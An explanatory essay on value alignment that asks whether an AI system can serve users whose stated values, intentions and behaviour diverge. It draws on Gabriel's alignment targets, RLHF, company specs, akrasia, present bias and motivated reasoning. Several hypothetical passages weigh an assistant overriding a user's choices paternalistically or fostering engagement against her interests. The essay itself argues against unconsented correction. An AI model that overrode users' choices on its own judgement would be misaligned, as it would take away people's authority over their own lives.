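# Limits of value alignment when people cannot reliably act on their own values

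## What value alignment assumes about the people it serves

Value alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in accordance with human values. It matters more as these systems become more autonomous and act too quickly for people to check each decision. Much of the work concerns whether a system will pursue the goal its developers intended, and whether it will keep doing so in situations it did not encounter in training. The people it serves raise a different problem, because they abandon plans, reason their way to conclusions that suit them, and judge differently when they are frightened, tired or angry. A system that faithfully follows what such a person says she values can leave her worse off by those same values, even if nothing is wrong with the system.

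*The self-unalignment problem*, an essay based mostly on the ideas of the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, starts from the point that alignment is a relation between two systems. An assistant is aligned with someone, in some respect, so nobody can judge its alignment by examining the assistant alone. The same assistant may suit a person whose requests reflect what matters to her and fail a person whose requests do not. The relation also needs to be defined, since "the system does what she wants" can mean several things.

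### Six things a system could follow

The philosopher Iason Gabriel drew up the list that much of the later discussion uses. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical part of the problem (how to build a system that reliably does what it ought to do) from the normative part (what it ought to do). On the normative part he finds researchers using different words as if they meant the same thing. Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 of the purpose "which we really desire", the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 speak of human values, and a group of machine-learning researchers wrote in 2018 of the user's intentions. Gabriel distinguishes six alignment targets, mainly for the case of one person and one system:

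- Instructions: the system does what she tells it to do.
- Expressed intentions: it does what she means by telling it.
- Revealed preferences: it does what her behaviour shows she prefers.
- Informed preferences: it does what she would want if she were rational and informed.
- Interests, or well-being: it does what is best for her, objectively speaking.
- Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that.

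The possible targets of alignment require different evidence. A system can infer a person's instructions and intentions from what she says, and her revealed preferences from what she does. To identify her informed preferences, someone must correct that evidence for ignorance and bad reasoning. A system could pursue her interests without consulting her at all. The moral target also includes what she and other people owe each other.

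Gabriel finds a problem with each of the first five. Obeying instructions literally can go wrong, as it did when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Intentions can be irrational or misinformed, and people's choices can harm them. A self-destructive person's preferences may remain self-destructive even when informed. An action such as stealing can be in a person's interest without the person being entitled to do it. Gabriel favours principles that combine some direction from the person with some objective limits.

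His sixth target is narrower than the everyday meaning of "values". Most people would count finishing a degree or being a patient mother among their values, and neither is simply a belief about what a machine morally ought to do. In the everyday sense, a person's stated values are whatever she says matters to her or says she wants.

### Where current assistants get their target

Chat assistants are trained partly on ratings and partly on written principles. The best-known way of using ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, commonly on the assumption that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores therefore give a probability of one half, which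 approaches 1 as A's lead over B grows. Developers then adjust the assistant by trial and error until its answers earn high scores. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) lists variants in which an AI model supplies the feedback or developers train the assistant directly on the preferences. In the basic version, the scores reflect which answers raters preferred on reading them and contain no information about what later happened to anyone who acted on those answers.

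The principles come from the companies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes at length the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read and gives it a crucial role in training. OpenAI wrote its counterpart, the Model Spec, mainly for people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target to train toward and evaluate against, usually set no more than three months ahead. The Spec ranks OpenAI's instructions above a developer's and a developer's above a user's, and it lets users change many of the defaults. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Both companies admit that their models fall short of the documents.

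None of this contains any particular user's values. The assistant gets those from what the user types and what the product saves of it, and its training governs what it does with them.

### Ana at midnight

Ana tells her assistant that she wants to finish her thesis by June and be asleep by eleven. At midnight she asks it to keep chatting.

If the assistant is aligned to her instructions, it keeps chatting, because "Keep chatting" is a command and her remark about eleven o'clock was not. If she had ordered it to stop talking to her after eleven, it would have two conflicting commands and would need a rule about which one to follow.

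An assistant that follows Ana's intentions must also work out what she means, which is probably another ten minutes and not until three. Gabriel borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's idea that intentions are parts of larger plans, which people leave incomplete and fill in as they go. Ana may still plan to sleep at eleven and be lapsing tonight, or she may have changed her plan over dinner. The assistant can't tell which from the request alone, so it makes sense to ask.

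An assistant that relies on revealed preferences infers what Ana wants from its logs. If she has stayed up past midnight talking to it on twenty of the last thirty nights, her behaviour suggests that she prefers conversation to sleep. By this method, the assistant should keep talking to her, and might reasonably start the conversation itself tomorrow. It should disregard what she said about sleep unless her behaviour supports it. If tonight is her first late night in a month, the case for talking is much weaker.

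Ana would most likely choose bed if she knew how losing an hour of sleep would affect tomorrow's writing and reasoned well about it. But Gabriel points out, following David Hume, that a person can have full information and reason well about means while pursuing any end. A perfectly informed Ana could still value the conversation more than the sleep.

Going to bed is also in Ana's interests, though less clearly than one might expect, because Gabriel's examples of the goods that make up well-being include autonomy and social relationships as well as physical health and education. An assistant aligned with her interests would have a reason to say goodnight even if she had never mentioned sleep and did not care about it.

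Somebody has to pick a principle before the moral target can guide an assistant. John Stuart Mill held that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Ana's late night harms nobody else, so an assistant that follows Mill's principle leaves the choice to her, while one that follows an ideal of compassion might press her to stop.

Each of these assistants is aligned with Ana under some definition, but they behave differently. The companies' documents combine the definitions. Anthropic asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, final goals, right to decide matters within her own life, and long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic". Anthropic also accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, which is close to Gabriel's fourth target.

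OpenAI's updated Spec includes a case much like Ana's. A user has asked the model to keep him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. As Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports, the model should ask him one question and then place the order if he confirms the exception. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask. Under that rule, Ana's assistant could at most ask whether tonight is an exception and then keep talking. Even that reads the rule generously, because she never asked the assistant to stop her. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, accepts the rule as a valid option but thinks users should be able to set stricter limits on themselves than it allows.

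### The argument that stated values suffice

There is a good case for relying only on the values people state. Ana knows more about her life than any company does. OpenAI also argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions at a very broad level. The argument for stated values has three premises.

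1. What a person says, chooses or approves gives access to her values.
2. Those values are consistent with one another.
3. Once the system acts on them, their realisation does not depend on steps she will fail to take.

Conclusion: she gets what she values.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the machine is competent and that nothing outside interferes. These are fair here because the doubt is about whether the person can reliably act on their own values.

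Systems use all three kinds of evidence covered by Premise 1: what Ana says in conversation, what her usage records show she chooses, and what she approves in ratings. Li, drawing on work by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, finds that most deployed systems rest on this premise. Their developers treat preferences as instances of values, so they expect a system that satisfies people's preferences to respect their values too. But the three kinds of evidence can conflict. Ana says she wants to sleep, chooses to chat, and at half past twelve would probably rate the chat highly. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, from curating data to overseeing the finished system, and they count bias and sensitivity to context among the weaknesses of those judgements. Motivated reasoning, the habit of weighing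 evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants, adds to the problem. Ana may be wrong even if she sincerely believes that a good talk will clear her head for tomorrow's chapter.

Premise 2 allows Ana to want a thesis, eight hours of sleep and some company, provided she has a reasonably settled view of how much of one she would give up for another. The premise fails if that view changes with the hour, so that at breakfast and at midnight she would give the assistant opposite orders and each time claim the authority to decide. *The self-unalignment problem* holds that people are commonly like this. It calls them "self-unaligned", meaning that a person would fail the same test she sets for the machine.

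Premise 3 is true of much of what assistants do. A user who wants a letter translated into Portuguese has what she wanted once she has a good translation. The same goes for a train ticket or repaired code, and the premise will apply to more tasks as systems become able to carry out longer ones unaided. It will never apply to Ana's sleep, because no system can sleep for her. The assistant could draft the remaining chapters of her thesis tonight, but then Ana would not have finished it in the sense she had in mind. Some of what people value is doing things themselves, and in those cases the premise amounts to a prediction that they will do their part.

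The assumption that people act on their values can fail even when the other two assumptions hold. Suppose Ana says she wants to go to bed at eleven, means it, and has no conflicting wish. The assistant understands this, says goodnight at a quarter to eleven, and stops talking. She picks up her phone and watches videos until one. Psychologists call this difference between what people intend and what they do the intention-action gap, and better knowledge of Ana's values would not have closed it.

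### Enough for what?

"Enough" could mean enough to prevent the system from harming the person, or enough to benefit her. We can find out whether the assistant harms Ana by comparing how she does with how she would have done if she had never installed it. Whether it benefits her in the way she hoped depends on how closely her June matches the one she described.

An assistant that ends the conversation when a student says goodnight, does not flatter her and never messages her to draw her back may well avoid harming her, but she may still not hand in her thesis until September. OpenAI's stated intention to optimise answers for the user's benefit, rather than for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", mostly concerns avoiding harm. Anthropic hopes that people will come away from Claude better off, which is much harder to achieve.

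Gabriel makes a related distinction between minimalist alignment, which ties a system to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, and maximalist alignment, which aims at the correct or best scheme for a whole society. He warns that a safe and reliable system could still be far from what people truly desire. For a single user, this gap can exist even without any dispute about the best scheme of values. Ana, for example, may agree completely with her assistant about the thesis and still not write it.

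An assistant that follows Ana's stated values may still harm her. Her midnight request is also something she says she wants. If the assistant grants it every night when she would otherwise have got bored and gone to bed, she loses sleep because it did what she said. It is debatable whether the assistant harms Ana or helps her harm herself, but she loses the sleep in either case.

Even if Ana's stated values are an insufficient target for the system, it does not follow that the system should correct her. That claim needs further support: that the system's guess about what she values is better than her own account, that stepping in would help, and that the system has the right to do so without her consent. A friend can see that Ana's resolution is failing and still have no right to lock her laptop. The system also has many options short of correcting her, such as asking whether she wants a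 reminder, offering at nine o'clock to set a stopping time, or not trying to keep her from stopping.

OpenAI's Spec, in a passage that thezvi quotes, counts a model that follows instructions only literally as a failure. It also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and says the model should not treat a prediction about what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made.

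The reverse inference also fails. Having good reason to dislike a machine that overrules them at midnight does not make what people say they want an adequate target, though plenty of people conclude that it does. Ana can be right that her bedtime is hers to decide and still miss her deadline in June.

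## Why people do not do what they intend

Ana watched videos until one in the morning even though nobody had misunderstood her or given her bad advice. Psychologists who study lapses like this start from intentions, which *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) describes as instructions people give themselves. Some intentions are about an outcome, such as finishing a thesis by June. Others are about an act that should lead to the outcome, such as writing on Tuesday from nine to eleven. The intention-action gap can occur with either kind.

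### Four ways to lose a Tuesday evening

Suppose Ana intends to write on Tuesday but does not. If she changed her mind because her supervisor told her at lunch to read two more papers first, nothing has gone wrong.

A person who does not do what she intended may have forgotten. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended act after a five-second delay, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. Or she may have lacked the means or the time, because her laptop broke or her sister needed someone to mind the baby. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports that health intentions predict behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances. One likely reason is that the same goal is harder to reach with less time and fewer resources.

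The remaining possibility, which philosophers call akrasia, is that Ana remembered, had a working laptop and a free evening, and still thought writing was the best thing to do, but watched videos instead.

Measurements of the gap between intention and action usually mix all four cases, because researchers record an intention and a later act but seldom what the person thought in between. Much of the gap probably arises because people change their minds. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, intention and behaviour correlated at 0.60 among people whose intentions held steady and at 0.27 among those whose intentions shifted.

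### Acting against one's own best judgement

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denied that akrasia ever happens, arguing that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will carry on with the worse one. His view has some plausibility. If Ana says sleep would be better for her health and stays up anyway, nobody is puzzled, because health is one consideration among several. But if she says sleep would be better all things considered, and then freely stays up, a listener may wonder whether she means it.

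Donald Davidson gave the standard modern definition in 1970. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets it out, a person acts akratically in doing *b* if she does *b* intentionally, believes that she could do *a* instead, and judges that, all things considered, *a* would be better. Davidson was certain that people do this. But he also accepted two principles that seem to rule it out:

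1. If she wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either.
2. If she judges that *a* would be better than *b*, then she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Together these imply that someone who judges *a* better, and thinks she is free to choose, never intentionally does *b*.

Davidson's solution was to distinguish two judgements that sound alike. "Everything I can think of favours going to bed" summarises Ana's reasons, while "Going to bed is better" is a verdict. The encyclopedia compares the difference to a detective who sees that the evidence points to Colonel Mustard but is not yet ready to declare him guilty. Davidson's second principle applies only to verdicts, so an akratic Ana breaks neither principle. She recognises that her reasons favour going to bed but does not conclude that it is better.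 Davidson still counts her as irrational, because a rational person does what all her available reasons favour.

Most later philosophers think this leaves out real cases. Michael Bratman imagines Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Sam has reached the verdict and is acting against it, which is impossible under Davidson's principles.

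One could give up the second principle. Alfred Mele argues that the strength of a want can fail to match the person's own assessment of the thing wanted, and that this happens when a reward seems close at hand. This fits Sam's case well, but the less the strength of his want depends on his assessment of drinking, the harder it is to say that he drinks freely and not under compulsion.

Richard Holton thinks that philosophers who equate weakness of will with akrasia, or acting against one's own judgment, have been describing the wrong failure. Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003) describes a man who is convinced that he ought to give up meat but has never intended to, and who admits this without shame. He is akratic, but few people would call him weak-willed. They would apply the term to a man who repeatedly vows to give up meat and keeps eating it. Holton therefore defines weakness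 of will as the unreasonable abandonment of a resolution, meaning an intention that someone forms partly to hold out against desires she expects to have later. Abandoning a resolution can also be reasonable, as when someone who resolved to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, drinks after one.

Holton had claimed that this is what ordinary people mean by weakness of will. After running experiments, he and May withdrew part of that claim in *What in the world is weakness of will?* and concluded that the everyday notion is a loose cluster to which several factors contribute. The distinction between the two failures is useful whatever people call them.

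Ana can fail in either way. If she is still talking at midnight and thinks she should be asleep, she is akratic. If at five to eleven she persuades herself that she writes better on little sleep, she is no longer acting against her judgement, but she has abandoned her resolution because of the desire it was meant to defeat. Alison McIntyre, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, argues that the first, clear-headed lapse is usually more rational. It is also easier for an assistant to detect, because an akratic Ana can admit that she ought to be in bed when asked whether tonight is an exception, while an Ana who has persuaded herself will sincerely say that she has changed her mind.

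### How large the gap is

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it. Conner and Norman put the average correlation between intention and behaviour at 0.42 across 465 studies, which means differences in intention account for about 18% of the differences in behaviour. The correlation drops to 0.22 in studies that control for past behaviour, because many people who intend to exercise next month also exercised last month.

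Correlations can't show what happens when someone's intention changes. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combines 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then measured their behaviour. The treatments raised intentions by d = 0.66 and changed behaviour by d = 0.36, where d is the difference between the treated and untreated averages in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated participant had a stronger intention than about 75% of the untreated group, but scored higher on behaviour than only about 64%. Both figures would be 50% if the treatments had no effect.

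Even 0.36 may overstate how much the change in intentions affected behaviour. Conner and Norman note that Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 studies in which the treatment hardly changed intentions (d = 0.07), yet behaviour still changed by 0.20. Some of the change in behaviour probably had another cause, such as greater confidence. Intentions still seem to matter, because the experiments that changed them most also tended to change behaviour most, with a correlation of 0.57.

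Later reviews cover fewer behaviours and differ on how much smaller the change in behaviour is than the change in intentions. Conner and Norman report a 2012 review of 11 experiments on physical activity, in which a change of 0.45 in intentions went with a change of only 0.15 in behaviour. They also report a 2016 review of 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, in which the figures were 0.64 and 0.41. Conner and Norman still regard Webb and Sheeran's analysis as the most comprehensive.

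Another measure of the gap is the share of people with an intention who fail to act on it. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, cite an estimate of 46% for physical activity. *From Intention to Enactment* (2026) gives a lower figure, roughly 35% of the students who intended to exercise regularly. Of all 1,670 students, about 43% intended to and said they did, while about 24% intended to and did not. The students reported their own activity and may well have overstated it.

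None of these percentages measures the rate of akrasia. Jekauc and colleagues argue that researchers often ask about a vague intention to exercise "regularly" and then count the minutes of exercise in a single week, which makes the link between intention and behaviour look weaker than it is. Intentions also change. In one study they cite, 71% of the variation in daily intentions to exercise came from the same person's intentions changing from day to day. Someone who intended on Monday to go running but changed her mind by Thursday may be recorded as failing to follow through, even though she never acted against her judgement.

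### A plan that reverses when the day comes

Economists have a simple model of how a sincere plan can fail without forgetfulness, new information or any lack of means. They call the cause present bias. In the version that Laibson (2018) presents under the name quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a person at time t adds up her present and future experiences as follows:

U_t = u_t + β(δu_{t+1} + δ²u_{t+2} + δ³u_{t+3} + …)

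Each u measures how good or bad a day is for her. The weights are 1 for today, βδ for tomorrow, βδ² for the day after, and so on. δ represents ordinary impatience, which grows steadily with the length of the wait. When β is below 1, it further reduces the weight on every day after today. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress that each u measures experience, not money, so the model applies as well to an evening's effort as to a purchase.

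If β = 0.5 and δ = 1, Ana counts everything after today at half its value and doesn't otherwise mind waiting. The effort of revising a chapter lowers her utility by 6 on the day she does it, and the relief and progress raise it by 10 the day after.

- On Monday, she looks ahead to revising on Tuesday. Both the cost and the reward lie in the future, so she halves both: 5 − 3 = +2. She plans to do it.
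- On Tuesday, the cost is in the present and she feels all of it, while she still halves the reward: 5 − 6 = −1. She doesn't do it.

Neither the chapter's difficulty nor Ana's knowledge of it has changed since Monday. If β were 1, revising would be worth +4 on both days. With these numbers, she will plan any task whose reward exceeds its cost, but carry it out only if half the reward exceeds the cost. She will therefore plan and then drop any task with a cost of 6 and a reward between 6 and 12. Ordinary impatience doesn't have this effect. If she discounts by δ alone, each passing day raises the weights on cost and reward in the same proportion, so a plan that looked worthwhile still does.

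What happens next depends on whether Ana expects the reversal. If she doesn't, economists call her naive. On Tuesday she judges that revising on Wednesday would be worth +2, so she puts it off. On Wednesday she does the same. She can continue like this until June, sincerely intending each evening to revise the next day.

Economists call her sophisticated if she foresees the reversal. Foresight alone won't get the chapter revised, because on Tuesday the task will still be worth −1 to her. But it gives her a reason to arrange on Monday for something that will make sure she revises on Tuesday. That arrangement would be worth 2 to her, so she would give something up to get it. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention a financial example, in which people who know they are present-biased put money where they can't reach it until later.

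Foresight helps more directly when a job has to be done once by a deadline, as in O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). Suppose Ana must submit a form by Wednesday, and the effort is 6 on Monday, 8 on Tuesday and 14 on Wednesday, when the office is busy. She gives later effort half the weight of immediate effort. If she is naive, she compares 6 now with half of 8 tomorrow, and waits. On Tuesday she compares 8 with half of 14, and waits again, so she submits the form on Wednesday at an effort of 14. If she is sophisticated, she knows on Monday that she would put it off on Tuesday too, so she compares 6 now with half of 14 on Wednesday and submits the form on Monday.

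O'Donoghue and Rabin show that people with present bias tend to take immediate rewards too soon, and that "sophisticated" people, who foresee their own bias, do so even more. Suppose Ana allows herself one long late conversation a week and would enjoy it most on Friday. She may reason that she is bound to give in by Wednesday, so she might as well have it on Monday.

Present bias doesn't explain the whole gap. Sheeran and Webb also list habits, which a familiar setting can trigger without any decision, and students' tendency to underestimate how long their coursework will take. They add that people often avoid checking their progress when they would rather not know. Ana could have no present bias and still find in May that two chapters take more than a month.

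### The objection that she never meant it

The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that there is usually any inner conflict to explain. He thinks much talk of self-control problems is social desirability bias, the tendency to say what other people approve of. He gives the example of a man who loses his wife and children because he drinks. The man may simply prefer drinking. He says he was a fool because that gets him some pity, whereas admitting that he likes whiskey better than his family would horrify people, and he can go on drinking either way. On this view, Ana prefers the videos and talks about her thesis because students are supposed to.

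The philosopher R. M. Hare had reached a similar position in 1952. He held that a person who fails to do what she says she ought to do either can't do it or is using "ought" only to report what most people would say. J. L. Austin replied to the first explanation with the example of taking two portions of ice cream at a college dinner. He did so without snatching or losing control, and he observed that people often give in to temptation calmly.

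Some stated intentions are probably lip service, since Sheeran and Webb report that intentions based on social pressure predict behaviour less well than intentions based on a person's own beliefs about the results of acting. But if all stated intentions were lip service, strengthening them should not change what people do. In the experiments that Webb and Sheeran collected, treatments that strengthened intentions also changed behaviour, although by less than they changed the intentions.

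*Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, is the best-known reply to Caplan. Alexander says he has never consciously pretended that he would rather study than browse Reddit, and he has tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone. People on diets generally don't eat cupcakes when they are alone, or they feel guilty if they do. If there is deception here, Alexander argues, people are deceiving themselves as well. A sceptic who accepts this agrees with him that the conscious mind produces the resolution and something else produces the behaviour. They differ only over which to call the real preference. Alexander chooses the conscious mind, because it is potentially rational and takes account of morality.

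Alexander's argument works against the claim that the drinker is knowingly lying, although it rests on introspection, and he concedes in a footnote that he could be lying about that too. He sides with the conscious mind too quickly. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought it best to get a doctorate in chemistry. Whenever she reconsiders, she discounts her growing restlessness and sadness and decides to persevere. But her talents lie elsewhere and she has good reason to leave, so if she quits on impulse, against her own best judgement, she does what she ought to do. Even if Ana sincerely intends to finish her thesis, her lost evenings may likewise be a sign that she has reason not to.

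A commenter on Alexander's post discusses another of Caplan's arguments, that if a person would stop a behaviour with a gun to her head, she must merely prefer to continue it. Others have pointed out that, by this reasoning, someone with a broken foot isn't injured if she would climb the stairs at gunpoint. A large enough threat can get almost anyone to do something hard, so doing it under threat doesn't show that it was easy.

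Willingness to pay for restrictions on oneself is better evidence than testimony or threats. A man who simply prefers whiskey has no reason to pay someone to lock it away, unless he wants to impress others. Ana has a reason even if nobody ever finds out, provided she has present bias and knows it. Paying is also behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who holds that behaviour shows the real preference. If she pays on Monday to have her videos blocked and spends Tuesday trying to get round the block, her behaviour shows two conflicting preferences. This answers the claim that she has no inner conflict, but it doesn't settle which preference deserves more weight.

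Caplan points out that few people have taken an interest in Stickk, a website where users can stake money on keeping their resolutions. Under the present-bias model, this is weak evidence for his view. According to Dean's *Temptation and Self Control* (2022), the theory predicts that people who suffer from temptation should want to restrict themselves if they are also sophisticated and certain about the future. A naive person expects to keep her resolution without help, and even a sophisticated person, who foresees the temptation, may want to keep her options open in case she falls ill. People who stake money are therefore good evidence of inner conflict, but the much larger number who don't could be untempted, unaware of their problem, or aware of it but unwilling to commit.

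### What advice and obedience leave undone

The third premise of the argument for stated values was that a person will do her own part. The gap between intention and action makes that doubtful for every goal she has to carry out herself.

Good advice works mainly by changing what someone intends. Webb and Sheeran's 47 experiments are a fair guide to what happens when it succeeds, and in them behaviour changed a good deal less than intention. An assistant might persuade people better than those treatments did, and the correlation of 0.57 suggests that this would help. But Ana doesn't need persuading, because she already agrees on Monday that she should revise her chapter, and she has the same facts on Tuesday.

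Obeying a request can sometimes help more than giving advice, because it can make the task easier. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to sort her notes and list the corrections, which reduces Tuesday's effort from 6 to 4. Revising is then worth 5 − 4 = +1 on the day, so she does it. In the model, any help that brings the effort below 5 is enough. A system that only observed her earlier Tuesdays might conclude that she didn't care about the chapter and stop offering to help.

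An assistant can do less about Ana's bedtime. It can give sound advice about sleep and stop talking at eleven if she asks it to, but at eleven the videos are still more attractive than they looked at breakfast. If-then plans and commitment devices are meant to change that moment in advance, but they also depend on Ana, who has to want them and set them up while she still thinks eleven is a sensible bedtime.

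## How motivated reasoning and emotion distort what people say they value

When Ana stays up against her own judgment, she still gives her assistant the right target, because she says she should be asleep. People can also go wrong earlier, while deciding what happened, what is fair or what they want. A wish or a strong feeling influences their conclusion, which they then report in good faith. An assistant that relies on their words starts from a mistake, and following those words more closely does not correct it.

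### How people reach the conclusion they want

The psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two motives that affect reasoning. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it turns out to be, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that both motives work by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person uses. With a directional goal, the process runs roughly like this:

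1. A student wants to believe that she will do well at university.
2. She searches her memory for support and recalls more of her past successes than her failures.
3. She combines things she knows into new beliefs that help, such as a theory about why people with her personality do well.
4. She accepts the conclusion if she has a case that would persuade a neutral observer. If she can't build one, she has to give the conclusion up.

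Ana feels objective because she doesn't notice that her search was one-sided, or that with a different wish she might have built the opposite case from the same memory. The limit in the fourth step still applies, though, and Kunda notes that people often accept unwelcome conclusions when they meet strong arguments. At five to eleven, Ana can't persuade herself that it is only nine o'clock, but she can persuade herself that she writes better on little sleep, because she remembers one good morning after a late night.

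Wanting to be accurate only sometimes improves people's judgement. In several experiments that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements to others showed less bias. In Philip Tetlock's studies, however, this expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. In one experiment it made judgements worse, because people thought harder about everything, including irrelevant information.

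### A lawsuit over a motorcycle

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 business students and randomly made one in each pair the plaintiff and the other the defendant in a lawsuit. The plaintiff was a motorcyclist claiming $100,000 from a driver after a collision. Both students read the same 27 pages of background and testimony, and each knew the other had the same pages. Before negotiating, each guessed what a judge had awarded on the basis of those pages, and earned money or course credit for a close guess. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they didn't settle, the defendant had to pay the judge's award of $30,560. Their results counted toward their grades.

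In 26 pairs, the students went straight from reading to guessing and negotiating. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the defendants', and 65% of the pairs settled. In the other 23 pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, which could easily be chance, and 96% of the pairs settled.

In earlier work that Babcock and colleagues describe, warning people about the bias changed neither its size nor the rate of settlement. The participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Asking for fairness didn't remove the bias either in a study by Simon, Stenstrom and Read, which Engel and Glöckner (2014) describe in *Role Induced Bias in Court*. Participants investigated a university cheating case on behalf of the university or the student. The researchers told them to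 be fair and objective, but their judgements still favoured the side they worked for.

The evidence from replication is mixed. In an earlier version of the lawsuit experiment, from 1995, some participants learned their role before reading the case, and others only after reading it and making their guesses (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this in a computer laboratory. Pairs again settled less often when they knew their roles first, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the view that there was no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nonetheless call the replication successful, which seems generous. The direction of the effect is credible, but the original figures probably exaggerate its size. The replication did not test the finding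 about listing weaknesses, which rests on 49 pairs.

### Could they simply have believed different things?

People can also disagree about the same evidence without any wishful thinking. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s argued that prior beliefs could explain every result psychologists had attributed to motivated reasoning. Bayes' rule shows how, because the odds a person should give a claim after seeing evidence depend on her earlier odds. She should multiply those earlier odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

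Suppose two people read a witness statement that is three times as likely if the driver was at fault as if the driver was not. One started at even odds, so she ends at 3 to 1, or 75%. The other started at 1 to 4 and ends at 3 to 4, or about 43%. Both reasoned correctly, and they now disagree about whether the driver was probably at fault. They could also reasonably disagree about the ratio if one has reason to distrust the witness.

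The researchers in the lawsuit experiment assigned the roles at random, so prior beliefs are a poor explanation of the results. On average, the plaintiffs had no more reason than the defendants to side with motorcyclists before they began. Something about having the role made the difference. The desire to win may not be the only cause, since a student who has to argue for the plaintiff will look for points to use even if she doesn't care who wins.

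Outside the laboratory, nobody assigns people their roles. A man who says that his sister exaggerates may be protecting himself, or he may be describing her accurately after knowing her for forty years. An assistant that hears only his side usually can't tell which.

Wishes can affect judgements of value as well as judgements of fact. Babcock and colleagues describe a study by Messick and Sentis, who told participants that a person who had worked seven hours at a task received $25, and asked what a person who had worked ten hours should get. Participants who had supposedly worked the ten hours themselves said $35.24 on average, while those who had supposedly worked the seven said $30.29. Payment strictly by the hour would give $35.71, and equal payment would give $25. Both standards are respectable, so each group could lean toward the one that favoured it and still believe it was being fair.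 In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that negotiators' judgements of a fair outcome also favoured their own side, in a task where failure to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money.

### What calm people fail to foresee

The economist George Loewenstein, who took part in the lawsuit research, also studied how emotion affects people's predictions about themselves. He calls one such error the hot-cold empathy gap. Fear, thirst and craving are "hot" states, and a person without them is in a "cold" state. People in a cold state underestimate how much a hot state will change what they want and do, and those already in a hot state underestimate how much it is affecting them, so they expect to go on wanting what they want now.

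In a 2008 study by Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues, smokers predicted how much they would value smoking at a second session. Some were craving a cigarette when they made the prediction and others were not, and those without a craving guessed too low, according to the glossary entry *Hot-cold empathy gap*. The entry suggests that this is why people who are trying to quit put themselves in risky situations, such as meeting friends for a drink. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap in hypothetical and real aversive choices* lists similar findings for thirst, heroin addiction and embarrassing performances such as miming in public. Smokers who are craving a cigarette can also make the opposite error and overestimate how much they will want to smoke in the future, according to *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals in nicotine dependence*.

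The gap helps explain why people can be naive in the economists' sense, sincerely expecting to keep a plan they have broken many times. At breakfast, Ana remembers that she stayed up last night, but she no longer feels the attraction of the videos and so underestimates it.

Calm people underestimate how strongly emotion affects behavior, in others as well as in themselves. This matters for RLHF, because a rater who compares two answers to a frightened user's message is probably not frightened herself. She may prefer the answer with the better advice and overlook that the user is too frightened to follow it.

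People also mispredict how they will feel. In a study published in 1998, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure (a permanent post). The professors expected success to make them considerably happier. Yet among people who had already been through the decision, those who were denied tenure were about as happy as those who got it. The study compared different people, so it can't show that any particular professor guessed wrong. Such predictions influence what people say they want, so someone who believes that being denied tenure would ruin her life will tell an AI assistant that nothing matters more than getting it.

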